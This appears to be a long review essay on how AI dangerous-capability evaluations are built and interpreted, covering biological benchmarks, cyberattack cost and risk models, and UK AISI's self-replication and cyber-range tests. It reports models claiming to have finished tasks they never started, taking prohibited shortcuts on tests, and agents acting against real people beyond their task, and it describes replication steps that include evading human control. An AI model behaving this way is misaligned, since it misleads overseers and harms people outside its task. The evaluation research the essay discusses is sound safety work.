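Epoch AI asked whether the tests give strong evidence that a model could help an amateur develop a biological weapon. Models had saturated some public benchmarks designed to measure practical laboratory skill. Even these benchmarks leave out many complications of real laboratory work, so Epoch AI is uncertain what a perfect score means. After a model scores high, its developer may be unable either to rule out the danger or to confirm it. Anthropic and OpenAI described roughly this position in 2025.

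*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM reporting standard. Each report had useful details that the others lacked, but all three were weak on examples of test material and on the exact conditions under which testers questioned the model. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's ability or the way testers prompted it.

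Comparing results across developers is harder still. Gupta and colleagues point out that evaluations differ in their definition of a non-expert, the threats they cover, their baseline, their scoring method and their method for turning scores into a decision. So if one company reports that its model crossed a threshold and another reports that its model didn't, the second model isn't necessarily safer.

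### Why the threat models stay private

The main reason for secrecy is information hazard, which is also why the bacterial benchmark's task list is restricted. OpenAI withheld the specific findings from its two pandemic experts because publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas. Musheno, writing for CSIS, accepts this reason and adds the risk of intellectual property theft, but wants developers to disclose enough about their methods and limitations for others to audit them.

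Developers have good reason to keep secret the lists of steps and the answers that worked, but much less reason to withhold the rest of a threat model, such as the actor's education and budget, the baseline, or the rule for combining results. Anthropic published its ratios of 2.8 and 5, which help readers judge its decision and would be no use to an attacker.

### What official guidance asks for

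Developers who sign the European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to write threat scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, including risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must base their risk modelling on these scenarios, using methods that are at least state of the art. Developers decide how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they should be. Stelling and colleagues note that signatories must also give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. A regulator can therefore examine material that the public may see only in summary.

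In the United States, NIST's misuse guidelines recommend that developers specify the actor, the chain of tasks and the harm. Musheno says the updated version takes a marginal-risk approach, which assesses what a model adds to the tools an actor already has. This baseline is closer to the tools available today than to those available in 2021, which OpenAI uses as its baseline, so a developer could reach different conclusions about the same model depending on which baseline it used.

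## Cyberattack chains: finding bottlenecks and estimating risk

Cyberattacks happen every day, and investigators have analyzed many of them stage by stage. This gives developers more history to build threat models on than they have for biological attacks, which are very rare. Two groups have used these analyses to work out where AI would help attackers most.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, looks for the stages that require the most resources from attackers and tests models on those. SaferAI, a non-profit, instead estimates the chance of success at each stage and uses the estimates to calculate a yearly cost in dollars. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) explains the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray,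 Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack.

### Finding the expensive stages

Google DeepMind researchers started with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and detailed records of past incidents. From these they chose seven typical attack chains, including phishing (deceptive messages), malware and denial of service (flooding a system until it stops working). They favoured attacks that are common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. The recorded attempts seem to come from known hacking groups using Google's model, Gemini. If so, they leave out attackers Google hadn't identified and anyone who used a different model.

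Murray and colleagues point out that some of these categories don't cover a full sequence of events. Phishing, for example, is only one step of an attack.

Rodriguez and colleagues measure the cost of attacks because a company can't use an AI's high score on a hacking puzzle to decide what to defend. They argue that expense has limited sophisticated attacks to well-funded groups. Finding an unknown software flaw can take an expert months, and if AI does part of that work, more people can afford to attempt these attacks. The researchers want to track the price of a basket of typical attacks. They compare this to how statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods.

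To find the expensive stages, the researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about 13 damaging attacks since 2010. Each expert covered two attacks, estimating how many days of work each stage would take a typical Google security expert without AI, and how much money that person would have to spend. The researchers valued the work at $500,000 a year and called any stage that made up at least 10% of the total cost a bottleneck.

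| Stage | What the attacker does | Average share of cost | Attacks where it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 19% | 7 |
| Weaponisation | Prepares the tools | 36% | 9 |
| Delivery | Gets the tools to the target | 8% | 4 |
| Exploitation | Uses a weakness to get in | 10% | 4 |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 3% | 2 |
| Command and control | Directs the tools from outside | 6% | 3 |
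| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or does damage | 18% | 5 |

If AI made weaponisation 90% cheaper, an attack with these average shares would cost about a third less, whereas making installation free would save only 3%. Annett's advice to work on the largest source of error follows the same logic. Even if weaponisation were free, the attacker would still pay the other 64% of the original cost, so AI has to help with several stages before the whole attack becomes cheap.

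The 10% threshold is rather low. If an attack's costs were spread evenly across the seven stages, each stage would account for about 14%, so all seven would count as bottlenecks and the analysis wouldn't narrow anything down. In practice, the 13 attacks had 34 bottlenecks, an average of about 2.6 each.

The shares also depend on whose costs the experts are estimating. An attack might have one stage that takes ten days of work and another that requires $5,000 of purchases. If labor costs $500,000 a year, or about $2,000 per working day, the work accounts for 80% of the cost. SaferAI's researchers assume that a cybersecurity professional in Russia earns about $30,000 a year, or $120 a day. At that salary, the work accounts for 19% of the cost, and the purchases become the main bottleneck.

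A single case can also change the averages greatly. When Rodriguez and colleagues leave out one unusually expensive attack, the average cost of the final stage falls from $525,000 to $16,500.

### Eleven challenges out of fifty

The researchers then chose 50 challenges that test the skills needed at the bottlenecks. The challenges came from the private collection of Pattern Labs, a security company, so the answers were unlikely to be in the model's training data. In each challenge, the model had to find a hidden piece of text using at most 30 commands.

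Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model, solved 11 challenges: both of the trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It often made small errors in long sequences of commands or got stuck trying minor variations of a plan that wasn't working, both of which are failures of integration skill.

Rodriguez and colleagues also give success rates by skill: 40% for avoiding detection and similar work, 30% for developing malware, 11.11% for gathering information and 6.25% for exploiting vulnerabilities. If each challenge counts towards one skill, the only counts that fit these percentages and the totals are 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16. One more success would have doubled the rate for gathering information. The researchers nevertheless list reconnaissance among the stages where AI shows significant potential, a judgement that must rest more on the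 records of misuse than on this test.

The framework calls for a score for how much a model reduces an attacker's costs. The published results are success rates and a colour-coded chart of possible savings, with no figure for the hours or dollars saved. Success rates alone are not enough to calculate those savings, because a model that solves one challenge in ten could still save an attacker a lot of money if attempts are cheap and the attacker can tell which one worked.

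Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model couldn't enable breakthrough attacks and would mainly add speed and scale. That was a reasonable conclusion from a result of 11 out of 50, but it is now outdated. On Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, GPT-4o solved 12.5% in May 2024, models from early 2025 solved about 20%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% to 60% later that year. In November 2025, Anthropic described what it called the first reported cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

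### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI wants to estimate the harm itself. Its method has six steps:

1. Choose a scenario, which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. The examples in the methodology paper allow 560 combinations, and the researchers modelled nine.
2. Break the scenario into parameters: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.
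3. Estimate each parameter for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help.
4. Choose indicators of a model's ability, usually benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how each parameter would change if attackers had a model with a given benchmark score.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

The parameters combine like this:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

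To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divide the attack into stages using 14 categories from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers behave. They leave out stages that the attack could succeed without and stages whose difficulty they have counted elsewhere.

They also have something close to a stop rule. They keep dividing until an expert could estimate each step and the steps capture the different ways AI might help, but they don't divide a stage that nearly always succeeds. Murray and colleagues explain why finer steps aren't always better. When experts estimate whether an attacker will get in, they can draw on experience of every way of getting in, while a list of specific ways will miss some. If the steps are very narrow, experts may also picture different attacks, and their combined estimates may not describe any real attack.

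When a stage has alternatives, the method records how they combine, as HTA plans do. Suppose an attacker has two ways to complete a stage, with 30% and 40% chances of success. If the attacker can try both and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 58%. If trying one rules out the other, the chance is at most 40%.

### A worked example: ransomware against small companies

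The cyber paper works through a scenario in which criminal groups of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They steal a company's data, lock its systems and demand a ransom. The estimates without AI are:

| Input | Most likely value | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 10 | 1 to 40 | Assumptions about the number of criminals, reduced using survey figures |
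| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | Judgment, after rough calculations gave 150, 350 and 400 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | – | Estimates for each stage, multiplied together |
| Ransom per success | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 | Industry surveys and assumptions |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million | Mainly one industry survey |

Ten groups each making 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attempt, carry out 128 successful attacks. At about $0.8 million each, these attacks cause roughly $102 million in harm a year.

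Even the inputs backed by survey data involve a lot of judgment. To estimate the number of groups, Murray and colleagues assume there are 700 "affiliates" (criminals who rent ransomware from its developers), and that about 200 of them are groups of ten. They then assume that 40% of the groups attack companies of this size, 40% of those both steal and lock data, and 29% of those get in by the route in the scenario. That leaves about nine groups, which they round to ten. Multiplying the percentages assumes that groups attacking small companies are as likely as others to use these methods.

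The number of attempts is even harder to estimate, because criminals don't publish their failures. From reports of successful attacks, the researchers estimate that each person carries out three or four successful attacks a year, or about 35 for a group of ten. Dividing by an assumed success rate of 10% gives 350 attempts. But their final inputs of 200 attempts and a 6.4% success rate imply only 13 successes per group.

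Some of the reports also count attacks per affiliate, and elsewhere in the model an affiliate can be a whole group. The estimated yearly harm is about $29 million if a group has three or four successes, but about $285 million if one person does, a tenfold difference before any effect of AI is included.

Murray and colleagues check their result against outside data. If every affiliate earned as much per person as these groups, total ransom payments would be about $600 million a year, fairly close to a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. This is somewhat reassuring, but the calculation relies on their assumption that there are about 3,000 such criminals. The check also covers only ransoms, which make up a fifth of the harm in the scenario.

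They also tested one of their expert reviewers by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three, so was evidently paying attention, but smaller errors would be harder to spot.

### Adding AI to the estimate

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers use models' measured scores on Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. They rely entirely on judgment to infer the effect on an attack from those scores, because nobody has data connecting the two.

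SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They imagined a model that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty, then estimated each parameter for attackers who had that model. With ten parameters and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to make 50 estimates, discuss them with the others and then revise them. One expert seems to have ignored the baseline and gave a value three times lower.

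This took so much work that the human experts covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five cybersecurity experts, and one real expert checked its answers for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The resulting estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

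The models of late 2025 raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers, but they also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average when the baseline range has a long upper tail. The two decreases therefore don't show that AI makes those attacks less dangerous.

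The simulation draws a value for each parameter from an expert's range, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. For quantities, it uses a curve whose average is:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If 1 and 40 were the absolute limits for the number of groups and ten were the most likely number, the average would be (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) ÷ 6, or 13.5. When several inputs are skewed like this, the average harm can be well above the product of the most likely values.

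For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' estimates give these results:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| A model that solves every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million figure isn't comparable to the $102 million figure without AI, because one is the peak of a simulated curve and the other is a simple multiplication. The ranges are more informative. With late-2025 models, the upper end is about 200 times the lower end, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

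### Can benchmarks carry this much weight?

In the ransomware scenario, Cybench is the indicator for how well attackers negotiate a ransom. It has no negotiation tasks, but it has some cryptography tasks, and good encryption might strengthen an attacker's position. Murray and colleagues say that neither benchmark is ideal for this and that the size of the ransom is probably only weakly related to either score. An expert who must base an estimate on such a score is mostly guessing how capable a model with that score would be in general.

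Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, had already objected to treating benchmark scores as evidence of risk. A score helps show whether a model can do something harmful, but not whether attackers would choose to use the model or how much damage they would do with it.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had been released in November 2022 and language models write convincing emails cheaply. Another organisation's count fell sharply that year after a free service for registering web addresses shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that writing emails was never the bottleneck. They acknowledge that attackers may have been slow to adopt the new tools, and their figures end in 2024.

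SaferAI's simulated experts reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They estimated that, of the nine scenarios, the models of late 2025 increased harm most in phishing by amateurs, partly because AI could write personalised emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda warned against this kind of inference. The conclusion may still be right, since the later models could also collect information about victims, but it needs evidence from actual attacks.

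Lukošiūtė and Swanda also wrote 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask an AI assistant, phrased so that their purpose wasn't obvious. Three models available in 2024 answered at least 90% of the questions, and got between 33% and 55% right. The researchers rated the risk as moderate because the help sped up familiar work, still required technical knowledge and didn't make new kinds of attack possible. This rating is also a judgment, and they said that a freely available model with much higher accuracy could change it.

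They consider the objection that nobody can predict which abilities will become dangerous, so evaluators should test widely to get early warning. They reply that resources are limited, so researchers have to set priorities. Both points seem right. Broad benchmarks can show that a model's abilities have changed, and a task analysis can then help evaluators decide whether the change matters.

Swanda later co-authored SaferAI's cyber paper, which includes factors that were missing according to the critique, such as the number of attackers and the damage they do. Murray and colleagues agree that experiments comparing attackers with and without AI would be better evidence than expert opinion. But such experiments are expensive, can't cover future models and can't include some attackers, such as a state's best hackers. The researchers also argue that publishing specific numbers lets critics say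 exactly which ones they dispute, and the ransomware example supports this.

### Does the method treat stages as independent?

As in a nuclear control room, the simple product rule would be wrong if success at one stage made success at the next more likely. SaferAI partly avoids this problem by asking for the chance of success at each stage given success at the previous one. Multiplying these conditional estimates gives the right answer if nobody can reach a stage without passing all the earlier ones.

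Such an estimate is hard to make. In the ransomware scenario, the researchers put the chance of spreading through a company's network at 65%, assuming the attackers have already gained high-level access. Their evidence includes general statistics about how small companies protect themselves. Companies whose defences have already failed several times are probably worse protected than average, so an estimate based on the average company could be too low.

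An attack may also use the same kind of step several times. The experts have to give one probability that covers every use and accounts for anything the attackers learn along the way. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult and may make the estimates worse.

If AI makes an attack more likely to succeed, more criminals will probably attempt it, but the simulation doesn't link the two. Murray and colleagues left out such links to keep the calculations manageable and suggest adding them later. The simulation does draw all its values from one expert at a time, so if an expert is pessimistic about everything, those pessimistic estimates are used together. This preserves differences between experts but doesn't correct mistakes they all share.

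The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders don't adapt. Both assumptions raise the estimates. However, experts who estimate average damage may not allow enough for rare disasters, which would lower the estimates. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

### Attacks that AI makes newly affordable

Both groups choose their scenarios largely from past attacks, but AI could make a different kind of attack worthwhile. Suppose attackers can reach a goal by one route for $100,000 or another for $300,000, so they all use the first. AI then halves the cost of the first route and cuts the cost of the second by 90%. An evaluator who studies only the first route will find that the attack now costs $50,000, but attackers can switch to the second and pay $30,000.

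A price index has the same problem when shoppers switch to a product that has become cheap, so statisticians update the basket of goods. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to make similar updates as they learn about new attacks, but this helps only after somebody has used the new route, or at least thought of it.

SaferAI's formula also has a problem with new attacks. If no amateur has ever attacked a certain kind of facility, the baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift still gives zero. Murray and colleagues say this requires a different approach, in which someone has to justify the new numbers from scratch.

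They also defend their focus on familiar attacks. In December 2025, they wrote that new scenarios would probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. One new scenario that experts had described to them was an AI agent acting as the attacker. The Hugging Face break-in, seven months later, was an attack of this kind. A single incident doesn't show that such attacks make up a large part of the total risk, but none of the nine scenarios would have covered it.

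Cyberattacks are common enough for researchers to check some predictions. One of SaferAI's models predicts that each group will carry out substantially more ransomware attacks of this kind once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues think security companies would be able to see this increase, and they also want to register predictions before experiments on uplift. A rise in attacks would still be hard to attribute to AI, because AI models, criminals and defences all change at the same time.

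### From biological test results to risk

Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) tried something similar for biology in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). As Murray and colleagues describe it, Righetti starts with a hypothetical test result, such as AI causing a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. He then estimates how much this would increase the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker.

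This starting point is closer to the harm than a benchmark score, because it describes what people can do with AI's help. Evaluators would need practical trials to measure it, and those trials still wouldn't show how many of the newly capable people would want to attack anyone. Evaluators also have far less history to check the estimate against. The lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk without AI, but it can't show how quickly the risk would rise if more people had the skills.

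## The UK AI Security Institute: component tests and whole-attack simulations

SaferAI's experts had to guess how a model's score on hacking puzzles would carry over to an attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has more direct evidence because it tests models on both single tasks and complete simulated attacks. It has also published a benchmark that covers only the component parts of a dangerous task, and carefully explained what such a test can prove.

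### Replication in four parts

AISI's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, is about autonomous replication, in which an AI system makes copies of itself that spread across the internet. A realistic test of the whole process would be hard to build because real computer systems are complex. AISI's researchers instead broke replication down with a modified fault tree, the type of diagram Fischhoff and colleagues used for a car that wouldn't start, with successful replication by a model as the "fault" at the top.

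AISI kept dividing tasks into smaller ones until each branch ended in something it could test. This produced four domains and 20 families of tasks. AISI gives the number of individual tasks as 86 in its diagram but 65 in its text.

| Domain | What the model has to do | Results in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Get a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up the model | Struggled against realistic security |
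| Obtaining resources | Get money or computing power | Good at renting computers, but failed identity checks |
| Replicating onto compute | Set itself up on new machines | Struggled |
| Persistence | Keep its access and avoid human control | Struggled |

The best of the seven models scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, or on nine counting only the hardest versions. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. This is a generous measure, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of independent attempts would score about 50%.

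AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, updates those results for 11 of the 20 families. On these, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models were succeeding more than 60% of the time. Models were still better at getting money and computers than at setting themselves up on new machines and staying there.

A more recent Anthropic paper, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), looked at the whole process as well as its parts. Small models could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in a simplified test. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

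### What a failed component can prove

AISI doesn't claim that a model could replicate if it passed every task in RepliBench. It argues from failure instead. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Every way for the model to replicate includes a certain component.
2. The model can't perform that component.
3. Nobody else will perform it for the model.
4. Therefore, the model can't replicate.

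AISI puts this more briefly and leaves the third premise unstated. It also claims only that, if its picture of the threat is right, a model that can't do all the tasks "likely" can't replicate. Developers can use such a result in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) to argue that the model lacks an ability it would need to replicate.

Passing every component test doesn't show that a model could replicate in the real world. The model may still lack the skill to combine the components, which was roughly the problem with Zhou and Freeman's small models. It would also have to stay undetected throughout, and AISI's tasks are simpler than the actions they represent.

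Even failing a component test doesn't prove that someone can't do the whole task. For example, someone who fails a driving test may still be able to get to the airport. They might take the train or get a ride from a friend, or they might be a good driver who failed because the examiner's car had an unfamiliar gearbox.

A fault tree can leave out a route, just as we forgot the train. We can rule out a goal with three alternative routes only if the model fails at all three and there is no fourth. Zhou and Freeman studied replication across cheap household devices, such as TV boxes, without a data centre. A model that spread this way wouldn't have to rent computers, so it might never face the identity checks that stopped the models of 2025.

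Someone else can also do a step for the model. AISI thought models would struggle to use the financial system "without human enablers", which leaves open what they could do with such help. And if a developer has already published a model's weights, the model doesn't need to steal them.

A test can miss a model's ability if it gives the model bad instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. In one experiment in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI improved the instructions and tools around a model, and the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. In RepliBench, some models claimed to have finished tasks they had never started. Others refused to continue once they noticed that the environment was simulated, though they may still have been able to do the tasks.

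Tests can also miss an ability by chance. A model that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts will fail all of ten attempts about 6% of the time. This matters for replication because a model might need to succeed only once.

The average benchmark score is also the wrong figure for this argument, because it doesn't show whether there are tasks the model always fails. A model might average 60% by succeeding in 60% of its attempts at every task, or by always succeeding at 60% of the tasks and always failing the rest. Only the second pattern suggests that replication is out of reach, and only if at least one of the failed tasks is necessary for it.

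Finally, newer models may succeed at tasks that the tested models failed. Developers released better image generators soon after AISI ran its tests, and AISI expected scores on the identity check to rise substantially.

### From single challenges to a whole network

AISI tests models on individual cyberattack tasks and on simulations that are closer to a whole attack. The individual tasks range from beginner to expert level, and in each one a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system. The simulations, called cyber ranges, are networks of computers that a model has to work its way through. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, focuses on technology that controls physical machinery.

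In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The model was also the first to finish The Last Ones, though in only three of ten attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of the same model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

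| Model | Finished The Last Ones | Average steps out of 32 | Finished Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 22 | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | – |

GPT-5.5 shows the gap between performance on single tasks and on a whole-attack simulation most clearly. AISI has six single tasks that it estimates would each take an expert more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 succeeded in every attempt at five of them, and in every attempt at the sixth once AISI removed its limit on how much text the model could process. But it finished the simulation in only three of ten attempts, even though the limit was 40 times the usual one for single tasks.

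Weak integration skill probably explains part of this. The security company Irregular's benchmark, *CyScenarioBench*, is based on the observation that models often do well on individual tasks but fail to put them in sequence, follow a branching plan or fix their own errors. Irregular says single-task tests therefore underestimate the risk. This seems backwards, since a test that misses a model's failures should make the model look more dangerous than it is.

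But AISI's single tasks aren't the steps of its simulation, so a model could also fail the simulation because it lacks a skill that the single tasks don't cover. To tell the two explanations apart, testers would have to give the model each of the simulation's own steps separately. AISI did some of this in 2025, when it tested models separately on each of the first three stages of a nine-stage simulation. The models seldom completed the second or third stage, so they would have struggled with the whole attack however good they were at combining steps.

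Whole-task tests can mislead in a different way. In its early failure at Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the result showed little about how well it could attack industrial equipment. A component test could have started it further along.

In both kinds of test, a model may pass a step without using the intended skill. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five models took prohibited shortcuts in 7.8% to 14.1% of AISI's test runs.

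### Average steps and full completions

Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps across ten attempts in April, an average of 22 per attempt. Its three complete attempts account for 96 of those steps, so the other seven averaged about 18 each. The average would have been the same if all ten attempts had stopped at step 22 and the model had never finished. Ten attempts with that average could include anywhere from zero to six completions.

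The average helps track progress while no model can finish, as with Opus 4.6. The number of completions better measures an attacker's success if the attacker needs control of the whole network, but an attacker who wants a particular file might already have it by step 22.

Small changes in reliability at each step can have a large effect on how often a model completes the whole attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model with a 30% chance of finishing would have a 96.3% chance of succeeding at each step, because 0.963^32 is about 0.30. Raising that to 98.4% would double its chance of finishing to 60%. Testers who tried a single step would need hundreds of attempts to notice the difference.

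The steps probably aren't equally hard. If they were, a model with a 30% chance of finishing would complete about 18 steps on average before its first failure, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. The hardest steps may come late in the attack, though with only ten attempts the difference could also be luck.

Luck could also explain why the newer version finished six times and the older one three. The newer version finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and that is better evidence of improvement.

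### What the token budget does

Models process text in small pieces called tokens. A token budget limits how many a model can use before the tester stops it. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

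AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The number of tokens doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so the success rate rises by about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. At the same rate, the model would need about 180 million tokens to reach 40%. A tester who stopped at 2 million could easily conclude that the model lacked the skill.

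AISI nevertheless limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks progress on its single tasks. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. In February 2026, AISI used this limit to estimate that the length of tasks that models could complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than this trend. The fixed limit makes models comparable over time, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what they can do. To show that a model is safe because it fails these tasks, a developer would need results with a much higher token limit.

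Models could use up to 100 million tokens in the simulations. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, so it might have completed more than three of its ten attempts with a larger token budget.

### Networks with nobody watching

Neither The Last Ones nor Cooling Tower had active defenders or penalized models for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that someone had already gained access to.

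Defenders could make an attack much less likely to succeed over 32 steps. Suppose they had a 5% chance at each step of catching the attacker and ending the attempt. The attacker would have a 19% chance (0.95^32) of going unnoticed throughout. If detection were independent of the model's other difficulties, a model that finished 30% of the time without defenders would finish about 6% of the time with them.

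Defenders also make it harder to try again. A model with a 30% chance of finishing on each attempt has an 83% chance of finishing at least once in five independent attempts on an unwatched network. But if defenders are watching, its first failure might alert the company, which could then close the gap the attacker was using.

Some of these skills carry over to real systems. AISI describes a model that found a five-step attack on a real system for less than £150. AISI's engineers could understand the attack once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. However, finding an attack is easier than carrying it out while someone is monitoring the system.

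### The harder simulation of December 2026

By December 2026, the best models could get through much stronger security. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a new simulated company network in which the designers hadn't planted any route for the attacker to find. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time.

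The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck. But GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes out of 12 don't prove that it always succeeds, since a model with an 80% success rate would do this well about 7% of the time.

AISI gave the models a goal and let them choose how to reach it. This partly answers Vicente's objection that task analysis overlooks routes nobody has taken, because such a test doesn't depend on a list of steps written in advance. But testers have no planned sequence to measure progress against, so they have a harder time telling which skill GPT-5.6 Sol lacked.

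Single tasks had given little warning of such a large difference. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the two models on several kinds of individual challenge:

| Type of challenge | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 100% | 94% |
| Finding and using software flaws | 100% | 85% |
| Avoiding detection | 52% | 51% |

A model with a 94% chance of succeeding at each step has a 14% chance of completing 32 independent steps, so a small difference on single tasks can become a large one over a whole attack. This may have happened here, although the two organisations used different tests and Irregular's scores aren't success rates for the steps of AISI's simulation.

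*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains that AISI's network had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI system to respond to an attack. This makes the scores for avoiding detection more important. GPT-6 Astra passed only about half of Irregular's tests of avoiding detection, so it might do considerably worse against an alert security team. Irregular also found that the model's successes didn't extend to fully hardened targets.

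The simulation was easier than a real attack in other ways. The network was small and had no real users, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer couldn't expect the same help. But AISI pointed out that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results.

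Cost would not be a major obstacle. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The five hours in Constantin's headline presumably refers to a faster run. At the $500,000 a year that Google DeepMind's researchers assumed for a security expert, $168 pays for about 40 minutes of work. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429.

Realistic tests can cause harm. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI had given the agents internet access because an attacker would have it. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI could resume most of its evaluation work by October.

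In the December simulation, the models worked alone. As Zorz notes, AISI didn't measure how much they could help a human attacker.

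## Laboratory trials with novices: from written answers to finished work

A model can carry out every step of an attack itself in AISI's network simulations, but in biology somebody usually has to do the laboratory work, so a model's advice matters only if a person can follow it. The American military found that written tests predicted hands-on skill only roughly. Researchers have now run a similar check on AI by giving novices a laboratory, a set of goals and access to language models.

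*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests.

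The participants received no training in laboratory technique and no instructions, only a goal for each task. They had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

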